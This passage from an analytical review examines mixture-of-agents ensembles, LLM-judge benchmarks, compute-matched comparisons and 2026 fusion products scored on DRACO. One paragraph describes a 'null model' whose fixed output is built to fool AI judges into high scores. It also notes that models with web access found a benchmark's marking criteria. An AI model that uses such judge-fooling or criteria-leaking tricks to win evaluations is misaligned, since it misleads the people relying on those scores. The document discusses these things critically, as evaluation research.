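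The size of the correction can also be hard to predict. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), a preference-tuning paper that still used AlpacaEval as its main test, compares two ways of tuning Gemma 2 9B, DPO and SimPO. DPO leads by 70.4% to 66.1% on raw win rate, but SimPO leads by 73.1% to 66.9% after the correction, even though their answers differ in average length by only 146 characters. A lead that appears in only one of the two win rates therefore deserves little trust, but MoA's lead over GPT-4o appears in both.

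Judges also like headings and lists, and Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression could include terms for these too. A term for lists would be a fitted coefficient times the difference in the number of list items between the two answers. Removing that term after fitting would give an estimate of the score if both answers used lists equally. Style control would have the same weakness as length control, because a list is sometimes the best way to present an answer.

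### Nine billion parameters, well above GPT-4o

Training a model to suit human or automatic preferences can raise its AlpacaEval score more than any ensemble described so far. *SimPO* (2024) introduced one such training method. For Gemma 2 9B, the researchers had the model write up to five answers to each training prompt and used a reward model to identify preferred and rejected answers. They then trained Gemma to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones. The method measures likelihood per token, so a long answer gets no advantage from its length during training.

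The table shows the results for Gemma and for Llama 3 8B, which the researchers tuned at three learning rates. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
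| Llama 3 8B, low rate | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, middle rate | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, high rate | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At the high rate, Llama's chat score doubled while its score on grade-school maths fell by 21 points. Gemma's other abilities neither declined nor improved. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second method, which gives more weight to training answers that the model would be likely to write itself. It took Gemma to 76.7%. With Llama 3 8B, it raised AlpacaEval from 26.0% to 48.6% but MT-Bench only from 7.97 to 8.14, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs.

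These scores put a 9-billion-parameter model 15 to 19 points above GPT-4o, and above the open MoA system too, but human voters ranked it lower. In Chatbot Arena, the SimPO-tuned Gemma was 25th as of 16 September 2024, compared with 36th for the original model. The improvement was real, and the tuned model ranked highest among those with under 10 billion parameters. But two dozen models still ranked above it, almost certainly including GPT-4o.

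The best evidence against reading MoA's 7.6-point lead over GPT-4o as a broad win is that a model can lead by 15 points on AlpacaEval and still rank much lower among human voters. Feuer and colleagues saw something similar on Arena-Hard, where an 8-billion-parameter model ranked above GPT-4. They describe its answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite", whatever the prompt.

Later tuning methods have raised old models' scores further. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained Llama 3 8B on answers by DeepSeek-V3. They then had the model judge pairs of its own answers against those references and trained it on its judgments. It reached 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B, trained the same way, reached 70.0% on AlpacaEval and 74.1% on Arena-Hard. Its Arena-Hard score was only about 3 points below MoA's.

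### A high score for no answer at all

As an extreme case, Zheng and colleagues, in the paper on cheating, built a "null model", a program that returns the same fixed text whatever the user asks. They designed the text to confuse the judge, and it contains no useful answer.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 86.5 | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| MoA, open models only | 65.1 | 77.4 | 9.44 |

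The MT-Bench scores are only roughly comparable because the judges were different versions of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, the null model, which gives the same reply to every prompt, had a raw win rate of 76.9%. The length correction added almost 10 points because the reply is short. Keeping the benchmarks' prompts secret would not have prevented the high score either, since the reply was developed without them.

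None of this suggests that ensemble scores come from cheating. Fixed texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval, so fooling the judge this badly takes deliberate effort, and fusers are not designed to do it. But a high score alone does not prove that the answers are good, so someone has to read a sample of them.

### Why a good correlation can mislead

AlpacaEval's rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena is weaker evidence about an ensemble than it seems. Wang and colleagues cite this figure, and agreement with people is the usual defence of these benchmarks.

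Suppose a system's score is its true quality q plus a taste term t, which covers everything the judge likes that doesn't make the answer better. If q and t are independent and normally distributed across a group of systems, then

correlation of score with quality = sd(q) / √( sd(q)² + sd(t)² )

where sd is the standard deviation. The square of this correlation is the share of a lead in score that one should expect to be a lead in quality. The next table uses invented spreads, in points.

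| sd(q) | sd(t) | Correlation | Share of a lead due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 20% |

The judge's tastes are equally strong in all three rows. A leaderboard that runs from very weak models to very strong ones resembles the first row, because differences in quality outweigh everything else. A builder choosing between versions of one ensemble is closer to the second or third. The formula also assumes that taste varies at random, but a fusing prompt that asks for full, structured answers raises t every time, and so does training on the preferences of a reward model with similar tastes. Dubois and colleagues similarly warn that length may predict human preferences well until builders start to optimise for it.

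Correlations fall when the systems are closer in quality. Lushtaku and colleagues tested seven general-purpose judges on 20 strong models from Arena's data and found rank correlations with human votes of 0.67 to 0.78. By the formula, about half of a lead among such models would reflect quality. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The test used only 100 prompts, the margins of error are very wide, and noisy votes lower a correlation without favouring any system.

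People's votes are very noisy. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark with human-written reference answers, annotators agreed on only 67% of comparisons. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement on single prompts with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The seven judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17 against the voters, and the researchers' own labels scored 0.2 on a separate set of prompts. A judge that disagrees with people at random is still useful because random errors mostly cancel over 805 prompts, whereas a consistent preference for headings skews the overall result.

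A benchmark can also track human votes more closely than it tracks correctness. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench, a set of questions with known answers. Chatbot Arena's correlation with LiveBench was 0.65, since human voters also reward qualities that an answer key doesn't measure.

### Gains that style cannot explain

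Fusion also helps on some tests with known answers, but less. On MATH, as described earlier, it put Qwen1.5-110B only slightly ahead of the best single model. AgentWiki's summary of the MoA research reports a similar result for the weaker Qwen1.5-72B, which solved 42.8% of the problems in the first layer and 55.2% by the third, less than a percentage point above WizardLM alone. Archon's fusers gained almost nothing on the two MixEvals.

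Giving a judge a good reference answer makes its grading more like marking against an answer key. Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human-labelled comparisons. With an ordinary prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with the human labels 72.3% of the time. With a GPT-4o answer and explicit instructions on how to use it, agreement rose to 79.1%. Just adding the reference to an existing prompt gave 74.0%. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 74.9%, came on a set designed to mislead judges. Rescoring the 2024 ensembles this way would show how much of their lead depends on presentation, although references by GPT-4o might favour GPT-4o.

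### What people think of ensemble answers

No human evaluation of MoA's or Archon's answers appears to exist, though one could be inexpensive. If people shared the preferences behind AlpacaEval's corrected scores, they would choose the open MoA system over GPT-4o about 58% of the time. Around 300 blind comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. HREF's annotators took about three minutes per comparison and earned $16 an hour, so 300 comparisons would cost roughly $240 at the same pace and pay.

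The HelpSteer3 comparison, described earlier, is the closest test of this question on general chat prompts. It favoured the system with critics and editors, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion.

In a larger test, *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compared a multi-agent system with a single agent on 120 health questions. Two people who had not helped develop the system compared the answers blind. They preferred the multi-agent answer 66.7% and 68.3% of the time, while the model judges preferred it 65.0% to 72.2% of the time, so the judges evidently did not exaggerate the advantage by much. But the agents have different roles in one pipeline, so this is not a test of fusing several open models' answers. The two readers also had no clinical training and may have liked fuller answers for the same reasons as the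 judges.

Public voting on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, offers another clue because xAI's Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent competes there with its single-model relatives. The system is private, but Cloudflare's product page *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* says it uses several agents that work in parallel on research tasks.

On 8 April 2026, the multi-agent version ranked ninth, behind Grok 4.20 Beta1 in fourth place and Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning in seventh, according to the bank MUFG's newsletter, *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026). These gaps may mean little, since the reasoning version had ranked eleventh in Arena's own monthly update, *March 2026* (2026). Still, the extra agents gave xAI no visible advantage with voters, perhaps because few everyday questions need several agents doing research.

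## Does the ensemble still win when both sides get the same compute?

In most of the comparisons so far, the frontier model answered once while the ensemble made 7 to 44 calls. A fairer test gives both sides the same number of tokens, amount of money or time, but the result depends on which of these is matched. In 2024 open models' tokens were much cheaper than GPT-4o's, so an ensemble could write almost 60 times as many tokens as GPT-4o for about nine times the money. Waiting time isn't proportional to token count or cost, because an ensemble makes many of its calls in parallel.

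### Calls, tokens and money

Three-layer MoA makes 13 calls as Wang and colleagues describe it, with six in each of the first two layers and one in the third. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list it at 19, which would fit three layers of six models followed by a separate fuser. But they list MoA-Lite, the two-layer version, at seven calls (six proposers and a fuser), and counting the same way gives 13 for three layers. They don't explain the difference, so they may have run a deeper version or miscounted.

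The table gives their averages per query. The last column gives the cost, calculated from the token counts and the prices they list for November 2024. GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while most open models cost $0.90 per million tokens of either kind.

| System | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 95 | 549 | $0.009 |
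| MoA, open models only | 19 | 25,109 | 17,422 | $0.038 |
| Archon, open, general-purpose | 35 | 51,113 | 31,508 | $0.074 |
| Archon, open, task-specific | 44 | 63,157 | 39,949 | $0.093 |

These costs are probably too low. Archon's pool includes Llama 3.1 405B, which cost $5 per million tokens, and MoA's input count looks too small. If each of the 19 calls generates 917 tokens, the 13 calls that have six drafts as input would process over 70,000 input tokens, not 25,109. The estimates of total computation are even less reliable. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that MoA uses about five times as many arithmetic operations per query as the open Archon system, although Archon processes more tokens with models of similar size.

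The Archon paper puts the extra time and money at about five times that of a single call, but its cost table shows higher cost ratios. On the three chat benchmarks and the two MixEvals, Archon's general-purpose system costs 6 to 8 times as much as GPT-4o and 9 to 12 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Wang and colleagues put the cost of MoA at $0.00852 per query with one round of fusion and $0.0315 with two. The second round less than doubles the number of calls but multiplies the cost by 3.7, because each added model reads all six answers from the previous layer. If every answer has L tokens and we ignore the prompt, one round takes 13L tokens, since the proposers write 6L and the fuser reads 6L and writes L. In the second round, six more models each read 6L and write L, which adds 42L and brings the total to 55L, or 4.2 times as much. The first round raised Qwen1.5-110B's AlpacaEval score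 by 17.4 points for less than a cent, and the second added 4.4 points for another 2.3 cents.

### The wait for the first word

A chat model normally shows its answer as it writes, so the user starts reading almost at once. MoA can't do this until the final fuser in its last layer starts, because each layer after the first needs the previous layer's complete answers in its prompt. The earlier layers write drafts that may not appear in the reply.

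Suppose each answer has 500 tokens and every model writes 50 tokens per second. GPT-4o would show its first word within about a second and finish in ten. Three-layer MoA would show nothing for 20 seconds and finish in 30, even with each layer's models running in parallel. One slow model would also delay its whole layer. Archon's general-purpose design with both open and private models has 13 steps that must run one after another, and the user sees nothing until the first 12 are done.

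Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using fewer layers, since the first round of fusion helps most. They also propose fusing answers chunk by chunk, but didn't test it.

### The case that ensembles were cheaper

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that MoA was good value. They plotted AlpacaEval scores against API prices from 22 May 2024. MoA-Lite cost about the same as GPT-4o and scored 1.8 points higher. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by about four points at less than half the cost.

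GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, an answer as long as GPT-4o's would have cost about $0.017, twice the $0.00852 for one round of fusion. But the full three-layer system cost about 3.6 times as much as GPT-4o.

The claim of equal quality is weaker because it depends on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, MoA-Lite trailed GPT-4 Turbo by almost 11 points and did no better than WizardLM alone. The prices are also a poor measure of compute, because they include each provider's margin and the prices for open models came from Together AI, where most of the paper's authors worked.

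A second plot uses computing instead of money, but its figures for the private models rely on guesses. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, so Wang and colleagues used a rumour that it consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each. GPT-4o's size was also unknown, and its lower price suggests a smaller model. Because the plot is meant to estimate waiting time, it counts only the most demanding proposer in each layer, which for three-layer MoA means three calls out of 13. It therefore can't show that MoA needed less total computing than GPT-4o.

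### GPT-4o with thirteen calls

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' component tests include a more even comparison, though they don't present it as one. They drew ten samples from GPT-4o, then used a critic, a ranker and a fuser, for 13 calls in total. The MT-Bench and Arena-Hard scores below are win rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System | Calls | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
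|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 1 | 44.7 | 57.5 | 48.1 | 88.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o, ten samples | 13 | 60.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 | 88.5 | 69.4 |
| MoA, open models only | 13 or 19 | 51.6 | 65.1 | 52.2 | 87.3 | 62.5 |
| Archon, open, general-purpose | 35 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.2 | 86.9 | 65.5 |

With the same number of calls, GPT-4o beats MoA on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Archon's open system still clearly beats GPT-4o on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, but it uses almost three times as many calls. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues allowed open and private ensembles 50 calls each, the private ones led on all five benchmarks, by 1.1 points on MixEval and by 8.8 on MT-Bench.

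Extra calls also help open models less at first. With a limit of ten calls, the best open ensemble scored no higher on Arena-Hard than the 45.6 that the best open model scored with one answer. The ensemble needed 20 calls to reach 59.4.

Equal money would favour the open models more. Ten GPT-4o samples cost about $0.087 before any critic or fuser reads them, close to the cost of a whole reply from Archon's open systems. A three-layer MoA reply costs as much as three or four GPT-4o answers. Neither paper reports how well GPT-4o does on a matching budget, so we can't tell from the 2024 results which side gave better chat answers for the same money.

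### Separating coordination from extra computing

An ensemble may score higher because its models read one another's answers, because it draws more samples, or because it does more thinking overall. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a way to separate these effects, called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. It records each system's thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to external tools, and sorts comparisons into four classes by what the side whose models don't communicate receives. The table shows the average accuracy of the multi-agent systems minus that of the other side, in percentage points, across nine published studies.

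| Class | What the other side gets | Comparisons | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One answer | 358 | −3.2 |
| B | A vote over several samples, with no budget matched | 360 | −5.1 |
| C | A matched budget or shared limit on a named resource | 114 | −1.2 |
| D | A range of budgets, compared at similar cost | 2 | +2.0 |

Across classes B and C, the multi-agent system scored 4.2 points lower than the single model on average and did not beat it in 74% of comparisons. Sampling alone accounts for many apparent gains. Of 123 multi-agent results that beat a single answer, 53 lost their lead when the single model's answer was chosen by a vote over several samples.

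In Choi, Zhu and Li's *Debate or Vote* (2025), one of the nine studies, taking extra samples improved accuracy and debate then reduced it. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A simple vote over five agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time, a gain of more than seven points. After the agents debated, they were right 71.5% of the time, which was 4.5 points better than a single answer but about three points worse than the vote.

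PACE also requires that, to show a gain from coordination, an ensemble must beat a baseline that uses at least as much of the chosen resource. A gain is ruled out if a baseline does at least as well while using no more than the ensemble. By the same logic, GPT-4o's narrow win over MoA on Arena-Hard is valid evidence against a gain there, because GPT-4o used only one call. MoA's win on AlpacaEval doesn't show whether fusion was a good use of the extra calls.

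Matching a debate token for token takes more samples than one might guess. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, the equivalent number of independent samples is

k = KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample, counting prompt and answer together. Five agents over three rounds make 15 calls. If r is 0.5, the reading adds another 20 samples' worth of tokens, so the fair comparison is with a vote over 35 samples, not five or 15.

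Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared the methods at equal compute, using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. A three-round debate among five copies scored 1.5 points below voting with the same number of tokens, though the margin of error allows for a gain of 3.5 points. A two-layer MoA scored 7.2 points below voting, and the margin of error excludes any gain. Debate also led all five copies to agree on a wrong answer more often, on 16.4% of questions compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

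The MoA result is for Self-MoA, since all the candidates came from one model. The fuser was also an 8-billion-parameter model, and earlier sections showed that models of that size fuse poorly. A larger fuser might not fall behind voting.

The averages across the nine studies are also less general than they look. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, one study supplies 180 of the 358 comparisons in class A, and class C includes only two studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says that the studies are not a random sample of the literature.

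The evidence is also thin for chat. Majority voting requires answers short enough to match exactly, so it can't be used on open-ended responses such as travel blogs. For free-form answers, PACE recommends comparing a multi-round system with one model call that reads several independent samples, when both use the same number of tokens. This is close to Li and colleagues' comparison of Self-MoA with three-layer MoA, where better samples could provide anything the second round of fusion added.

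### Other tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single model and an ensemble the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes to itself before answering. They tested both on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The ensemble splits its tokens among several workers, and a judge picks the best answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four models and both question sets.

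| Thinking tokens | Single model | Ensemble with a judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens the ensemble trails by 8.5 points, because each worker gets only a fraction of the thinking a single model can do. The gap nearly closes at 10,000, where the single model has stopped improving and the extra budget does it no good. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the ensemble was even slightly ahead at that budget, by 71.9% to 69.2%, though the margins of error overlap. An ensemble thus makes more sense once further thinking by one model no longer helps. (The 100-token row mostly reflects single models that barely reasoned at all.)

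Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model can read, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. If M depends only on C, a result known as the data processing inequality says that M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This is a good argument against having copies of one model summarise things for each other. It is weaker against mixed ensembles, because a different model's message also draws on what that model learned in training, some of which may be missing from both C and the first model's weights. The argument also assumes that the single model uses everything in C. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context tokens with random ones, a chain of agents working step by step did better than the single model.

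Reading has a cost even when it's informative. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied debates in which each agent's reading and thinking share one fixed window of W tokens. With n agents, a question of q tokens, messages of m tokens and a fixed overhead of c, the room left for thinking is

g = W − q − (n − 1) · m − c

If W is 4,000, q is 200, m is 500 and c is 100, an agent in a pair has 3,200 tokens left to think. An agent in a group of eight has 200, which is probably too few to solve anything difficult. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, voting over independent samples matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of window and group size. The gap almost disappeared with large windows, which are closer to what most people would use for an ensemble today.

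*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found much the same with small models. Debates among three agents over three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 points on grade-school maths and 6.6 on MMLU, but did no better than a vote over nine samples from the same model. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long.

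More elaborate designs have the same problem. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that design multi-agent systems automatically, including ADAS and AFlow, on graduate-level science, hard maths, software repair and web research. The generated systems cost up to ten times as much as a vote over five samples from the same model and usually did no better. The main exception was hard maths, where they helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison closest to the argument about open ensembles is between model generations, where GPT-5 with a five-sample vote reliably beat the systems built on GPT-4o while using less than half the tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cautions that the voting scores in this study are maximums, which favours voting.

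The clearest opposing result comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who compared debate, MoA, voting and self-refinement by computing time per task on MMLU-Pro and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. They conclude that multi-agent methods use compute more efficiently. This is the class D study in the PACE table, where its two comparisons show an average gain of two points. Nguyen and colleagues point out that each agent in the study had its own context window, so reading did not use up space for reasoning. That may explain part of the disagreement, and it shows that the result depends heavily on which budget a researcher holds fixed.

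### Sending each prompt to one model

Routers and cascades avoid running every available model on every prompt. A router is a small model that predicts which of the available models will answer a prompt best and calls only that one. A cascade calls a cheap model first and moves to an expensive one only if the answer looks inadequate. If the cheap call costs $0.001, the expensive one costs $0.01, and 30% of prompts go on to the expensive model, the average cost is 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = $0.004. Both methods cost far less than an ensemble, and a router also lets the answer appear immediately.

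In Chen and colleagues' test of four small models, a router that always picked the best model for each dataset would have captured 3.2 of the 5.1 points that their weighted peer-review system gained over the best single model, with one call per prompt instead of 36. Real routers make mistakes, and routing is harder than ranking because the choice comes before any answers are generated. Routers also can't combine two good answers, which is how fusion gains most on chat prompts.

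Models in 2026 still have complementary strengths that a router could use. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared open and private models on a security benchmark with several stages, from identifying attack techniques to writing a detection rule. No model led every stage, and six models led or tied for the lead in at least one. The paper recommends routing each stage to the best model for it but doesn't test this.

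In the same results, GLM-5.3-flash, an open model, had a higher overall score (0.74) than the best private models, Grok 4.6 (0.71) and Claude Opus 5 (0.69). A run cost $2 with GLM, $28 with Grok and $50 with Claude. A router could save little money compared with using GLM alone, so it would have to improve quality to be worthwhile.

### Training one model on the ensemble's answers

An ensemble can also generate answers in advance to train a single model, which then replies to users with one call. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), by MoA's lead author and several co-authors, tests this approach under the name Mixture of Agents Alignment. A group of open models produces data for supervised fine-tuning, in which the small model learns to reproduce good answers, and then for SimPO-style preference tuning.

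| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the ensemble's data | 57.2 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 79.2 |
| MoA, open models only | 65.1 | 77.4 |

The trained model almost equals GPT-4o on AlpacaEval but remains 31 points behind on Arena-Hard. The scores come from different papers, but differences in setup are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. An 8-billion-parameter model can apparently learn much of what earns a high score from AlpacaEval's judge, but less of what harder prompts require.

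Training on the ensemble's data also worked better than training on data from GPT-4o alone. The researchers also report that models trained on MoA's answers surpassed their earlier abilities, so the method doesn't need a stronger model as teacher. But when a stronger open model exists, its answers may work just as well. Shi and colleagues' version of Llama 3 8B, trained with the help of DeepSeek-V3's answers, scored higher on both benchmarks than the model trained with the ensemble's data.

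Training a single model on the ensemble's answers saves more money the more the model is used. At MoA's 2024 price of $0.0315 per query, ensemble answers to 22,000 training prompts, about the number used to train Llama 3.3 70B in the HelpSteer3 work, would cost around $700. Answering a million user prompts with the ensemble would cost $31,500. Training costs extra, but a busy service would recover that quickly, and its users wouldn't have to wait for three layers of models to finish.

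## Do the gains carry over to research and agent tasks?

Despite the extra cost and the wait, several companies and open-source projects offered ensembles as products in 2026. They promoted them less for chat than for research questions, which require searching the web and writing a report, and for agent tasks, in which a model works through a job step by step with tools such as a browser or a command line. Part of the appeal was that an ensemble might replace a strong model that users could no longer access. *I tried Hermes Agent's Mixture of Agents (MoA)* (Morishige, 2026) reports that US export rules led Anthropic to suspend its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers on 12 June 2026.

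### OpenRouter Fusion

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one interface. Its Fusion service, introduced in May 2026, works in three steps:

1. A panel of proposers receives the prompt in parallel. Each can search the web and open pages.
2. A critic reads all the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only some of them cover, and what they all miss. (OpenRouter calls this model the judge, but it doesn't score anything.)
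3. A fuser writes the reply from that analysis.

The company's evidence comes from DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks by Perplexity AI in ten areas, including law, medicine, finance and product comparison. Each task has about 39 weighted criteria. Roughly half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover breadth and depth, presentation and citations. Some criteria have negative weight, so an answer with dangerous medical advice loses marks. The judge, here Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, checks each criterion three times.

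This is a better test than AlpacaEval for a system that tends to write more, because padding earns no marks and false additions can lose them. It still suits fusion well, because answers that cover more of the criteria score higher and a fuser can combine content from several drafts.

Thomas, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, the company's updated announcement from June, gives these scores out of 100.

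| Who answers first | Who writes the final answer | DRACO score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 69.0 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 68.3 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8, twice | Opus 4.8 | 65.5 |
| Fable 5 alone | – | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | – | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | – | 60.0 |
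| Opus 4.8 alone | – | 58.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | – | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | – | 43.1 |

OpenRouter's headline claim was that its panel of three cheaper models beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and came within 1% of Fable 5 at half the cost. The scores support that, but the ensemble was not open, because Gemini 3 Flash is a closed model and so is Opus 4.8, which wrote every final answer. Gemini was the weakest member of the panel, so dropping it might not lower the score much. Replacing Opus as the writer would be harder, and OpenRouter doesn't report results with an open model in that role.

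The panel's win over GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is also less impressive than it seems, because DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, narrowly beat both by itself. The panel beat its best member by 4.4 points. OpenRouter didn't test Opus fusing three DeepSeek answers, a test that would show whether the other two models contributed anything.

The comparison with Fable 5 is even less precise. Fable's content filters blocked seven of the 100 tasks, and Thomas left those out of its average. Counting them as zero would lower its score from 65.3 to 60.7. Excluding them from the panel's average too would be fairer to Fable, but the post doesn't give that figure. If the panel averaged 50 on those seven tasks, its score on the other 93 would be 65.8, slightly above Fable's, but if it averaged 80, its score would be 63.5. The 0.6-point gap between the panel and Fable therefore can't show which is better.

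### Same tools, more searching

Single models and panel members had the same tools. Pulse 2.0's *OpenRouter Introduces Fusion To Combine Multiple AI Models* lists them as web search, web fetch and bash, a command line on which a model can run programs. After noticing that models with web access had accidentally found DRACO's marking criteria, OpenRouter also blocked the sites that host them.

Even with the same tools, a panel may have been able to do more research than a single model. Each run had a fixed limit on tool calls. If every panel member had the same limit as a single model, a panel of three could make three times as many calls. Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with a higher limit.

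The most informative row in the table is therefore Opus 4.8 paired with itself. Two Opus runs, fused by Opus, scored 6.7 points more than one, and swapping one of the two for GPT-5.5 added another 2.1. So about three quarters of the mixed pair's gain doesn't require mixing models. This portion could come from the additional searches, the critic's analysis or the second attempt at writing. Thomas credits the synthesis step with a meaningful part of it, but the test can't separate the effect of that step from the effect of the extra searching. A single Opus run with twice the tool calls would have helped separate them.

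The cheap panel also scores 0.8 points below the Opus pair. Opus writes the final answer in both setups, and three drafts from other models were no more useful than two drafts from Opus itself.

The post gives no margins of error, which matters with only 100 tasks. Suppose the difference between two systems' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average difference then has a standard error of 15 / √100, or 1.5 points, so leads under about three points could easily be luck. On that assumption, the Opus pair's lead over Opus alone is too large to be explained by luck, and so, probably, is the panel's lead over DeepSeek, but the 2.1 points gained by mixing in GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

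OpenRouter suggests using Fusion selectively. A fused answer often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one, and its price is the total for all the calls involved, according to OpenRouter's product page, *Fusion*. Thomas advises against replacing a coding model with it, and notes that DRACO has none of the long-running tasks that he considers Fable 5's strength.

### The same panel in three tests

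Two other sets of results make the June scores look less stable. Thomas (2026), in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, had published a first round of results on 29 May, using Gemini 3 Flash as the cheap panel's fuser. On 17 June, TrustedRouter, another company with a fusion product, compared its own DRACO runs with OpenRouter's in *New SOTA* (2026).

| System | OpenRouter, May | OpenRouter, June | TrustedRouter, June |
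|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.4 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6 | 60.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0 | 43.1 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3 | 53.7 | – |
| The three cheaper models, fused | 63.8 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| Fuser for those three | Gemini 3 Flash | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |

In May the fused answers scored almost 22 points above the best member of the panel, which would be the largest gain of any ensemble described so far. By June, however, DeepSeek's individual score had risen by 20 points and Kimi's by 26. The June runs included a command line and the May runs apparently didn't, but that made hardly any difference to GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so a fault in the May runs of DeepSeek and Kimi seems a more likely explanation. The panel's own score changed by less than a point, although its fuser was much stronger in June. The May post also doesn't mention blocking the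 sites with the marking criteria, and a panel that searches more is more likely to find them. For these reasons, the June gain of 4.4 points is the better figure to use.

In TrustedRouter's runs, GPT-5.5 alone scored 63.0, and the three cheaper models, again with Opus 4.8 as the fuser, scored 62.6. The difference is tiny, and TrustedRouter has a rival product to promote, but its runs used the same panel on the same tasks and did not reproduce the claimed win over GPT-5.5.

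TrustedRouter also tested a panel of five, adding GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to the three cheaper models. With Opus as the fuser it scored 70.6, higher than anything in OpenRouter's table. With GPT-5.5 as the fuser it scored 62.2, slightly less than GPT-5.5 scored without any panel. Two effects of about the same size are visible here:

- Adding two frontier models to the panel, with the fuser unchanged, gained 8.0 points.
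- Changing the fuser from GPT-5.5 to Opus, with the panel unchanged, gained 8.4 points.

In OpenRouter's tests, Opus was a far better fuser than GPT-5.5, even though it did worse when each model worked alone. The 2024 chat experiments had the same pattern, with WizardLM answering best alone but fusing poorly. On research tasks too, then, a builder has to test how well each model fuses answers rather than pick the one that does best alone.

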